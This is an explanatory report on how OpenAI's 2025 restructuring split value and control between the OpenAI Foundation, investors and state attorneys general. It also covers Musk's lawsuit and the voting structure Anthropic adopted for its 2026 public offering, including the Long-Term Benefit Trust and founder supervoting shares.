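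The 21-day notice gives California time to investigate a change but no right to veto it. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's list, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), covers many of the same subjects and requires notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

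The commitment to the Charter is weaker than it looks. Not For Private Gain welcomed the Charter's survival but argued that its promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and start helping it would legally bind the Group only if the promise were in the Group's certificate of incorporation. The certificate does not include it.

### The warrant

The Foundation also received a warrant that gives it more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. According to OpenAI, the further the price is above this tenfold target when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. If the price passed the target in the eighth year but fell back below it by the fifteenth, the Foundation would apparently receive nothing from the warrant.

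A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. The restructuring valued OpenAI at roughly $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. Because the target is a price per share, issuing new shares would raise the company value the Foundation needs. Issuing 30% more shares would raise it to $6.5 trillion.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation could receive or the formula that links that number to the share price. Its public description also omits the exact target, what the Foundation would pay for the shares, and what happens if another company buys OpenAI before the warrant expires.

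The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 valued its rights to OpenAI shares at about $26.8 billion, roughly a fifth as much as the stock it already owned, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. These rights appear to be the warrant, which would make it a substantial asset. But without the warrant's formula, nobody can work out from this valuation what the Foundation would receive at a given share price.

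OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Because Microsoft's stake was slightly larger at closing, this is true only if the warrant pays off or Microsoft's percentage falls below the Foundation's.

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the safety committee toward releasing models quickly. The Foundation's ordinary shares already give it a reason to favor growth at any time, but the warrant rewards only a surge in value that comes by 2040.

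### What the Foundation gave up with the caps

A simple calculation shows when the Foundation is better off with a fixed stake. Let V be the total amount that OpenAI eventually distributes, and C the total of the investors' caps. Under the old structure the nonprofit would receive V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. The owner of a 26% stake receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when:

V − C = 0.26V, so 0.74V = C, and V ≈ 1.35C

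The fixed stake pays the nonprofit more than the caps would have if distributions are smaller than about 1.35 times the caps, and less if they are larger.

According to testimony in Musk's lawsuit, the capped claims under the 2023 agreement totaled $275 billion, including the nonprofit's own claim of about $6 billion. Excluding the nonprofit's claim, C is about $269 billion, which puts the break-even point at about $363 billion. The table shows one case below that point and one above it.

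| Total distributed | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part at 26% | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $31 billion | $78 billion | $47 billion more |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion | $471 billion less |

If these were the only two possible outcomes, the caps would be worth more on average than the fixed stake once the chance of the trillion-dollar outcome exceeded about 9%. A charity might still prefer the fixed stake because its payouts vary much less between the two cases.

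The calculation leaves out several things, and some of them could change the answer:

- **Rising caps.** Microsoft's cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. If every investor's cap had done the same, C would reach about $1.7 trillion after ten years and the break-even point about $2.3 trillion. After 15 years the break-even point would be $5.6 trillion.
- **Later investors.** The 2023 figures exclude everyone who invested afterwards. Those investors' claims would have reduced what was left for the nonprofit, especially if some had no cap.
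- **Dilution and the warrant.** New shares reduce the 26%, and the warrant may increase it.
- **The size of the company.** The table assumes that OpenAI distributes the same amount either way. OpenAI argued that the old structure made it harder to raise money, so the company might have earned less with the caps. To make up for the $471 billion loss in the second case, the change would have to raise total distributions from $1 trillion to about $2.8 trillion.

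The first of these matters most. If the caps stay at their 2023 level, the nonprofit gave up most of its claim on the outcome the caps were meant for, a company so profitable that its investors could not reasonably keep all the proceeds. If all the caps grow by 20% a year for a long time, the fixed stake is better for the nonprofit in almost any outcome short of several trillion dollars. The trial established the 20% increase only for Microsoft's cap.

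### Whether the nonprofit received a fair price

Critics objected to the price before the final terms were public. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two attorneys general to reject a plan that would have given the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. After the deal closed, Not For Private Gain proposed comparing the combined value of the 26% stake and the warrant with the value of the nonprofit's old claims under the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. If the new package is worth less, the public has lost money that OpenAI had promised it. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because OpenAI has not disclosed the full terms of the profit caps or the warrant.

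OpenAI replies that the Foundation's directors had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) adds that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Before the terms were final, the company told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

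The unanimous vote is weak evidence of a fair price because seven of the eight directors went on to sit on the board of the company whose investors gained from the removal of the caps. The state reviews are stronger evidence. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser and made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of the main aims of its review. California's agreement not to object rests partly on a representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and the attorney general expressly relied on information from OpenAI. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's announcement gives a value for the claims the nonprofit gave up.

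The Foundation did much better than it would have under the $30 billion proposal, and its stake is valuable even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. Whether 26% and a warrant were enough depends mainly on how likely it was, as of 2025, that OpenAI would make trillion-dollar distributions, and on how fast the caps were rising.

### Assets and grants

The nonprofit had become a very small grantmaker by the time of the restructuring. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created the for-profit, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. It began 2025 with about $14 million.

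By December 31, 2025, the Foundation owned about $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock as well as the $26.8 billion in share rights. The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.03% of the value of the stock. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months, but its later commitments are also small relative to its assets.

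| Announced | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Health and AI resilience | $25 billion, with no deadline |
| December 2025 and June 2026 | Community nonprofits, first round | $50 million |
| March 2026 | Grants across all programs over about a year | At least $1 billion |
| May 2026 | Workers and economies affected by AI | $250 million |
| October 2026 | Community nonprofits, second round | $50 million |

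The programs overlap, so these amounts should not be added together. "AI resilience" covers technical work to reduce the risks of AI. Its subjects include model safety, tools for young users and preparedness for biological threats, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The health program includes Alzheimer's research and public health datasets. Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026) describes the May commitment as money for grants, partnerships and practical projects. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the October round went to 163 organizations, including arts groups and local newsrooms, and the recipients may spend the money as they choose and need not use OpenAI's products.

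The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months but had so far paid out only several hundred million dollars.

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, so the 5% payout rule for private foundations does not apply to it. On $140.2 billion of stock, that rule would require about $7 billion a year, seven times the amount the Foundation approved in those eight months.

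If the Foundation became a private foundation, it would also face limits on business holdings. Because it owns about a quarter of the stock and appoints the whole board, it would probably have to sell shares or give up votes. Its classification as a public charity therefore protects its control of OpenAI, but it also lets the Foundation give away money as slowly as it chooses.

There are reasonable arguments for a slow start. Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is stock in a company that is not publicly traded, so it cannot spend most of that wealth quickly. It hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026, and a new organization that tried to give away $7 billion in its first year would probably waste some of it. The shares it keeps may also become more valuable.

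Not For Private Gain answers that OpenAI's own leaders expect AGI very soon, so money for safety and for workers should be most useful now. The $25 billion pledge is the clearest example of slow spending. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to fulfill it, and OpenAI has published no term that would stop it from taking longer.

Whether the Foundation or OpenAI Group pays for a project also affects who bears the cost. When OpenAI Group spends $100 million, the Foundation bears about $26 million through its stake, and the other stockholders bear the rest. When the Foundation spends $100 million on something the company would otherwise have paid for, the Foundation bears the full cost and the other stockholders save about $74 million. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, to which Amazon, Anthropic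 and Microsoft appeared to be contributing company money.

Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Many of its grants so far have gone to independent community groups, but they do not settle the question, because in September 2026 the Foundation still had no chief executive of its own and most of its directors also governed the company.

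### Dilution and the planned stock market listing

The Foundation owned 26% of the company at closing. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, or $840 billion with it. If the Foundation still owned 26% just before that round and bought no new shares, its stake fell to about 22.6%. The stake's value would have risen to about $190 billion, because the new investors paid a much higher price per share than the October valuation implied. That estimate is consistent with Not For Private Gain's figure of close to $200 billion in September.

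A proposal for AI companies to give the federal government 5% of their stock could further reduce the Foundation's stake. OpenAI has not said whether its contribution would come from new shares or from existing ones, such as the Foundation's.

Reuters reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was aiming for a stock market listing as early as September. OpenAI filed confidentially for the listing in June and described the timing as undecided, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). In July, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) called on the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, to get involved in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. By September, reports suggested that the listing would happen in 2027 or sooner.

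A listing would make it much easier for the Foundation to sell shares and pay for grants. It would also bring in shareholders who had no part in the 2025 negotiations and may object to a charity choosing every director. The California memorandum does not name a listing among the actions that need the Foundation's approval or 21 days' notice. However, OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N shares or, with limited exceptions, to create new stock that votes on directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. If they do, the Foundation could apparently sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's entire board.

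## Who can enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose

The Foundation can appoint and dismiss every director of OpenAI's company, but this helps the public only if the Foundation's board uses its powers for the charitable mission. If the board does not, someone has to take it to court. The mission's intended beneficiary is all of humanity, a group too large and indefinite to sue on its own behalf. American law leaves enforcement mostly to state attorneys general, with a smaller role for a charity's own directors and sometimes its donors. Stockholders have a limited right to sue a public benefit corporation, but that right covers the company's duties, not the charity's.

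### Who may go to court

A central case in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, is *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). Three of a college's 26 trustees accused the other 23 of turning a school of osteopathy into a conventional medical school. The attorney general had reviewed the change, found no harm to the public interest and declined to act. The Supreme Court of California let the three trustees sue anyway. It called the attorney general's test "clearly incorrect", because a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. The court also doubted that an attorney general would always hear of wrongdoing, which fellow trustees are better placed to notice, or have time to pursue it.

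The *California Code, Corporations Code* now lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, the use of a charity's assets for something other than their proper purpose. The table applies these rules to OpenAI.

| Who | Right to sue | Main obstacle at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | The office chooses its own cases |
| The Foundation itself | Yes | Its board would have to agree |
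| A single director or officer | Yes | Most directors also govern the company |
| Someone with a contractual or property interest in the assets | Yes | Few people have one |
| A donor | Yes, according to the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit | The donor must show that the gift had a specific purpose, and must sue in time |
| A private person with the attorney general's permission | Yes | The office may refuse |
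| Other members of the public | No | They can only petition the attorney general |

OpenAI argued that this statute did not apply to it because it is a Delaware nonprofit. In a January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, since OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and mainly operated there.

A director can sue without the support of the rest of the board. The majority cannot end the case by voting that director out, according to Justia's summary of the 2023 ruling in *Turner v. Victoria*. The directors who left OpenAI after dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023 could therefore have continued a lawsuit if they had started one while in office.

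Donors' rights are less settled. An influential 1959 summary of American trust law did not allow the person who created a charitable trust to sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition expressly allows such suits. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer version. She also relied on a California case in which a court let a donor sue over a university's failure to properly fill a chair in heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded.

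Musk's gifts reached OpenAI through donor-advised funds and another charity. OpenAI argued that Musk gave up any legal interest in the money when he handed it to those intermediaries. The judge ruled that Musk could still sue, because the funds had passed the money on as he advised. If other courts agree, donors who use donor-advised funds will keep some power to enforce the purpose of a grant, even though they no longer own the assets.

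### The 2024 plan and the campaigns against it

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was considering a new structure that would make the nonprofit "sustainable" and better funded. Under the plan, the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. OpenAI needed the cooperation of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who oversees charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, who oversees the nonprofits incorporated there. Both were already examining the company. In January 2025, Bonta's office asked how OpenAI intended to move assets out of the charity (The Markup, *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, 2025).

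Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, objected within a day or so of the announcement. He was concerned that a rich nonprofit working on other things would give the company too much freedom to become a normal business (The Decoder, *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives*, 2024).

The larger campaigns that followed wanted different things:

- **A full price for the charity's assets.** On April 9, 2025, about 60 nonprofits and labor groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta to sue. They wanted a full account of the charitable assets before any restructuring continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The petition obliged Bonta's office to respond but not to sue.
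- **Continued control.** Later that month, legal experts, nonprofits and former employees published an open letter through Not For Private Gain (2025). They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity and that building AGI is not itself the mission. On this view, no payment could compensate the charity for losing control of the technology.
- **A separate charity.** Public Citizen considered the nonprofit a "rubber stamp" for the business and wanted the attorneys general to dissolve it and give its assets to new charities. A commentary in CalMatters (2025) also called for a fully independent nonprofit.

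On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

The reversal partly met the second demand but made the third harder to achieve. The existing nonprofit board would stay in charge of both the company and the charitable money. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta that this arrangement would keep the funding for charity in line with the company's revenues and profits. In August, opponents including Nobel Prize winners and former employees signed an open letter, organized with the advocacy group Encode, asking OpenAI for much more transparency. In October, the attorneys general accepted the restructuring in return for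 commitments on safety, control and notice.

Musk's lawsuit was pending throughout these negotiations. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion but offered a fast trial, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI therefore had more than one legal reason to give up its original plan, and its own account does not show how much each mattered.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk sued in August 2024. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent, and said he gave it on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. OpenAI argued that the donations were ordinary gifts for its general purposes.

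The difference mattered because a general gift to a charity does not create a separate trust, while a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, can. Gonzalez Rogers called the question a "toss-up" in March 2025, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). In January 2026 she ruled that a gift's specific purpose could be the same as the charity's existing mission, but left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached the conditions.

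By the time of the trial, Musk's remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Musk also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach. Fortune (2026) reported before the trial that Musk wanted the court to restore OpenAI's nonprofit status and remove Altman and Brockman. A damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

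Much of the evidence for Musk came from private documents that the judge summarized in the January order. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the other founders committed to the nonprofit or left. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman gave similar assurances. In November, Brockman wrote privately that a promise to stay nonprofit would be "a lie" if they formed a for-profit company three months later. Converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "morally bankrupt," according to another note. After creating the capped-profit partnership in 2019, OpenAI moved all of its employees and substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the business.

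In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI's donors had funded an open project so that its staff could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

OpenAI's witnesses described Musk as a rival who had failed to get control. Musk had suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and later founded xAI. Altman had sent Musk the partnership's draft terms in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither message, but on the day of the announcement he asked Altman to say explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the new business.

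Those messages supported OpenAI's argument that Musk had sued too late. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, the cutoff was August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. Musk replied that the changes had been gradual and that OpenAI's disclosures had hidden how much the nonprofit was giving up. He said the decisive breach came with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

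### How the case ended

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. That was the first question on the verdict form, so they never reached the main dispute (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding that day and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026). She formally adopted the verdict on May 20.

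OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the decision was substantive, while Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the time limit a technical defense. Each is partly right, because the jury had to weigh evidence about the history of the dispute, but its answer does not establish whether OpenAI broke its promises.

The ruling left several questions open:

- whether Musk's gifts created a trust with enforceable conditions;
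- whether OpenAI's leaders breached it by building a for-profit business;
- whether Microsoft knowingly helped them;
- whether Musk's own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should have defeated the claims.

It also did not decide whether an attorney general or a Foundation director could bring a similar case.

Musk promised to appeal. Because other claims in the lawsuit were unresolved, he first asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the charitable claims. By mid-August 2026 she had not done so, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. xAI's 2026 appeal against OpenAI is part of a different lawsuit about trade secrets.

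The unresolved claims in Musk's case concern competition and advertising, and OpenAI has claims of its own against Musk. On July 1, the judge appointed a mediator for everything in the lawsuit that has not reached final judgment (MLex, 2026). That apparently includes the charitable claims. A private settlement could therefore end the case before any appeals court considers what OpenAI owed its donors or whether donors may sue.

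The time limit is a weakness of relying on donors. OpenAI's structure changed in stages from 2019 to 2025, and outsiders learned some of the financial terms only because the case went to trial. A donor who sues after the first change may have trouble proving that it harmed the charity, but a donor who waits for better evidence may lose the right to sue.

### California's investigation and the letter to the SEC

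During the trial, on May 6, 2026, the Eyes on OpenAI coalition asked Bonta to reopen his 2025 agreement. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) cites text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that raised questions about whether Microsoft had handpicked OpenAI's board. The coalition also requested an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of the Foundation's governance.

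Two members of the coalition, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, wrote in July that Bonta's office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation into OpenAI" in reply to a public records request. They do not say what the investigation is about, so the reply does not show that the office is reconsidering the restructuring. A group of state attorneys general is also investigating the company on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

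The Eyes on OpenAI coalition also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's planned stock market listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. Aguilar and Bracy warn that the Foundation could keep control even after selling its shares, and that a court or regulator could decide the Foundation received too little in 2025 and order the company to give it more shares.

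If a challenge led to extra shares for the Foundation, they would dilute all other shareholders, including new ones. Aguilar and Bracy say that no independent appraiser confirmed a fair price, although Delaware hired an independent financial adviser. Without a published valuation, investors cannot judge how likely a challenge is to succeed.

Other state attorneys general have also asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's listing. They are concerned that state pension funds may have to buy the stock once it is added to pooled investments the funds own, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*.

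The SEC's job is to protect investors, and it does not enforce a charity's purpose. A company could disclose every conflict between its business and its mission and still satisfy securities law. But fuller disclosure, for example of the warrant's terms, would help the people who can enforce the mission.

### How far public enforcement can be relied on

In May 2025, attorneys general persuaded OpenAI to reverse course and keep the nonprofit in control without going to trial, which is good evidence that they can influence a very powerful company. Musk, by contrast, spent almost two years on a lawsuit that produced no ruling on the mission. But the attorneys general got a compromise. Not For Private Gain points out that the mission now comes before profit only in safety and security decisions.

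But the attorneys general had unusual bargaining power at the time, because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not oppose the restructuring and some of its investors had set a deadline for completing it. Now that the new structure is in place, an official who wants to change it may have to sue. Under California's statute, a court may cancel a contract only if all the parties to it are in the case, cancellation is fair, and nobody paid money under the contract in good faith without actual notice of the charitable restriction. OpenAI's investors almost certainly knew of its mission, but they might argue that they did not know of a specific restriction on the assets.

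The officials also have wide discretion. In June 2025, California refused to reconsider its decision not to join Musk's lawsuit, telling him there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). Asianet Newsable, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman assured Bonta about two weeks before the October agreement was announced that OpenAI would stay and expand in California. Keeping a large employer in the state may be good for Californians, but it is not OpenAI's charitable purpose. The court in *Holt* criticized an attorney general for applying a public-interest test instead of the charity's purpose. Asianet's report does not show that Bonta made the same mistake, but the public has little way to check because the talks that led to the agreement were private.

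Some discretion in enforcement is useful, because a charity that anyone could sue would spend much of its time and money in court. Discretion also lets an attorney general refuse to help either side in a commercial dispute. OpenAI accused Musk of using his lawsuit to sabotage a competitor, and in April 2026 it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate his conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

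So far, the evidence for public enforcement comes mainly from one negotiation, in which OpenAI needed something from the officials. The officials have not yet shown that they can detect and correct a gradual drift from the mission in the company's ordinary decisions. A Foundation director with no seat on the company's board, such as Zico Kolter, is in a better position to notice such a drift. Under California's statute, that director could sue without permission from an attorney general or the rest of the board.

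## Who controls Anthropic: the trust, the founders and the public shareholders

At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors and owns a large part of the stock. Anthropic separates these roles. A trust with no claim on the profits elects most of the directors, and a company whose members are seven co-founders casts a majority of the votes on most other matters. The public has been able to buy shares since November 2026, but public shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

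### The trust Anthropic designed in 2023

The co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. They made it a Delaware public benefit corporation with the stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. They did not think this legal form was enough. When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it explained that the form lets directors weigh the public interest but gives them little incentive to do so, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

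Anthropic based its argument on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it treats them, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. Anthropic expected AI to have exceptionally large externalities, including economic disruption and threats to humanity, and expected the law to lag behind the technology. It therefore wanted a majority of its directors to answer to people with no financial stake in the company.

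Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the design as outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. The charter set July 2024 for the second seat and November 2024 for the third. Investors in the 2023 funding round and later rounds received a seat of their own.

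The trustees also have a broad right to request information and resources from the company, which may refuse requests in order to protect customers' confidential data or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The company must give them advance notice of certain major actions. But unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, the trustees cannot stop a model's release themselves. To stop one, they have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they elected.

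Anthropic intended the trust to deal with rare and serious questions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks when skipping the tests would let them reach the market sooner. It did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business decisions. It called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others.

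### The trustees and their record

As of October 21, 2026, the trust had four trustees and one vacancy, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only original trustee still serving;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and whose government experience, Anthropic notes, includes the National Security Council and the State Department;
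- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees, who serve one-year terms, have chosen their own successors, though they must consult the company's directors and chief executive. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said trustees hold no equity, do not share in profits and are paid only for their time and service.

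These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but trustees can still have other reasons to please the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted improperly as a trustee, but a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to antagonize its executives.

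The trust has also been short of trustees. Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms by the time Cuéllar joined. For most of the period from January to October 2026, three trustees could elect a majority of the board.

The trustees' most visible work has been to appoint directors. When Anthropic (2026) announced the departures of Bahl and Robinson, Shah credited them with helping to appoint Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Kreps's election until May 2024. Anthropic (2026) closed its first annual Public Benefit Report with a commentary from the trustees, who also advise the company's leaders.

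None of this tests the trust's independence, because appointing well-qualified directors whom the company welcomes is much easier than removing one over the founders' objections. Anthropic has not mentioned a removal in its announcements about the trust.

The current trustees have little background in technical AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees and now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, ran a research group on AI alignment, but the present four come from global health, national security, economics and physics. The blogger Zvi concludes from a close reading of the listing documents that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with these backgrounds may be adequately equipped to choose directors and judge whether executives are honest with them, but they are less well equipped if they have to decide whether a model is too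 dangerous to release and the company's own researchers disagree.

### The November 2026 offering

In August 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders. The company published its prospectus in late October. On November 18, it priced the offering at $83 a share, with trading on Nasdaq to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

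The offering consisted of 980 million Class A shares, worth about $81 billion. Anthropic sold 956 million of them and received about $79 billion before fees. The seven founders sold the rest, about $280 million worth each. The price put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. Buyers therefore acquired only about 5% of the company by value.

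The listing changed control of Anthropic much more than it changed ownership. Through a company called Founder LLC, the founders acquired a new share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, whatever else they own. Founder LLC can now decide the election of every director whom the trust does not choose, so the investors' own board seat has apparently disappeared.

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe their terms, and Zvi adds details about Classes E and N.

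| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total | A full share of dividends and sale value |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors, a majority of the board | Nothing |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | Nothing |
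| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A narrow set of special matters | Nothing |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |

Anthropic's Class N shares let holders share in profits without voting, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares let its Foundation choose the directors. Anthropic's generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes as a wholly owned company for giving money away, will also hold Class N shares, so it will not vote.

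The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings before the offering, and a second article from Financial Express gives the figures afterwards. The seven together kept about 1.68 billion Class A shares, including options and stock units. At the offering price these were worth about $139 billion, or roughly 9% of the company. Each founder's own shares carry another 1.6% of the general vote. If all seven agree, they cast about 61% of it:

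50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%

The Class F share keeps its votes when Anthropic issues new stock or the founders sell theirs. In an ordinary company with ten-vote shares, founders who sell enough stock lose control. Anthropic's founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, could donate every share they own and still cast 50.1% of the vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can also vote 4.6 million donated shares, because the donor-advised funds that own them gave him irrevocable proxies.

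### Three decisions under the new structure

If a Class T seat becomes vacant, only the trust votes to fill it, so neither Founder LLC nor the Class A holders can elect a rival candidate. The trust can also later remove the director it elected.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. If the trustees wanted Dario Amodei to leave, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people willing to act. A majority of the board could then vote to dismiss him. The trust's power is strongest as a threat, because directors do not have to follow the trustees' instructions but may lose their seats if they ignore them.

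The trust's majority may also be narrow. Anthropic's board had seven members when Kahn described it in October, so a majority could be as few as four. Zvi notes that one of the Class T seats has more complicated rules than the others. If the trust has only four seats and cannot freely choose who fills one of them, it may need another director's support to win a vote.

When one of the other seats is vacant, Founder LLC casts 50.1% of the vote and the Class A holders cast 49.9%. The LLC's members decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven founders can choose the director, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The four would win even if every Class A holder, including the three other founders, voted for someone else. They would own about 5% of the company by value. Anthropic warned Class A buyers in the prospectus that they could not change the outcome of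 such an election "regardless of how they vote".

The trust's directors and the founders can each block a merger. Delaware's default rule requires approval from the board and then from the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock. Suppose a larger technology company offers $3 trillion for Anthropic, twice its value at listing. If the trust's directors think the buyer would abandon the safety mission, they can vote the offer down, and the stockholders never vote on it. If those directors approve, Founder LLC can still block the deal or can supply the stockholder majority by itself. The Class A holders, who would double their money, can neither force the sale nor stop it.

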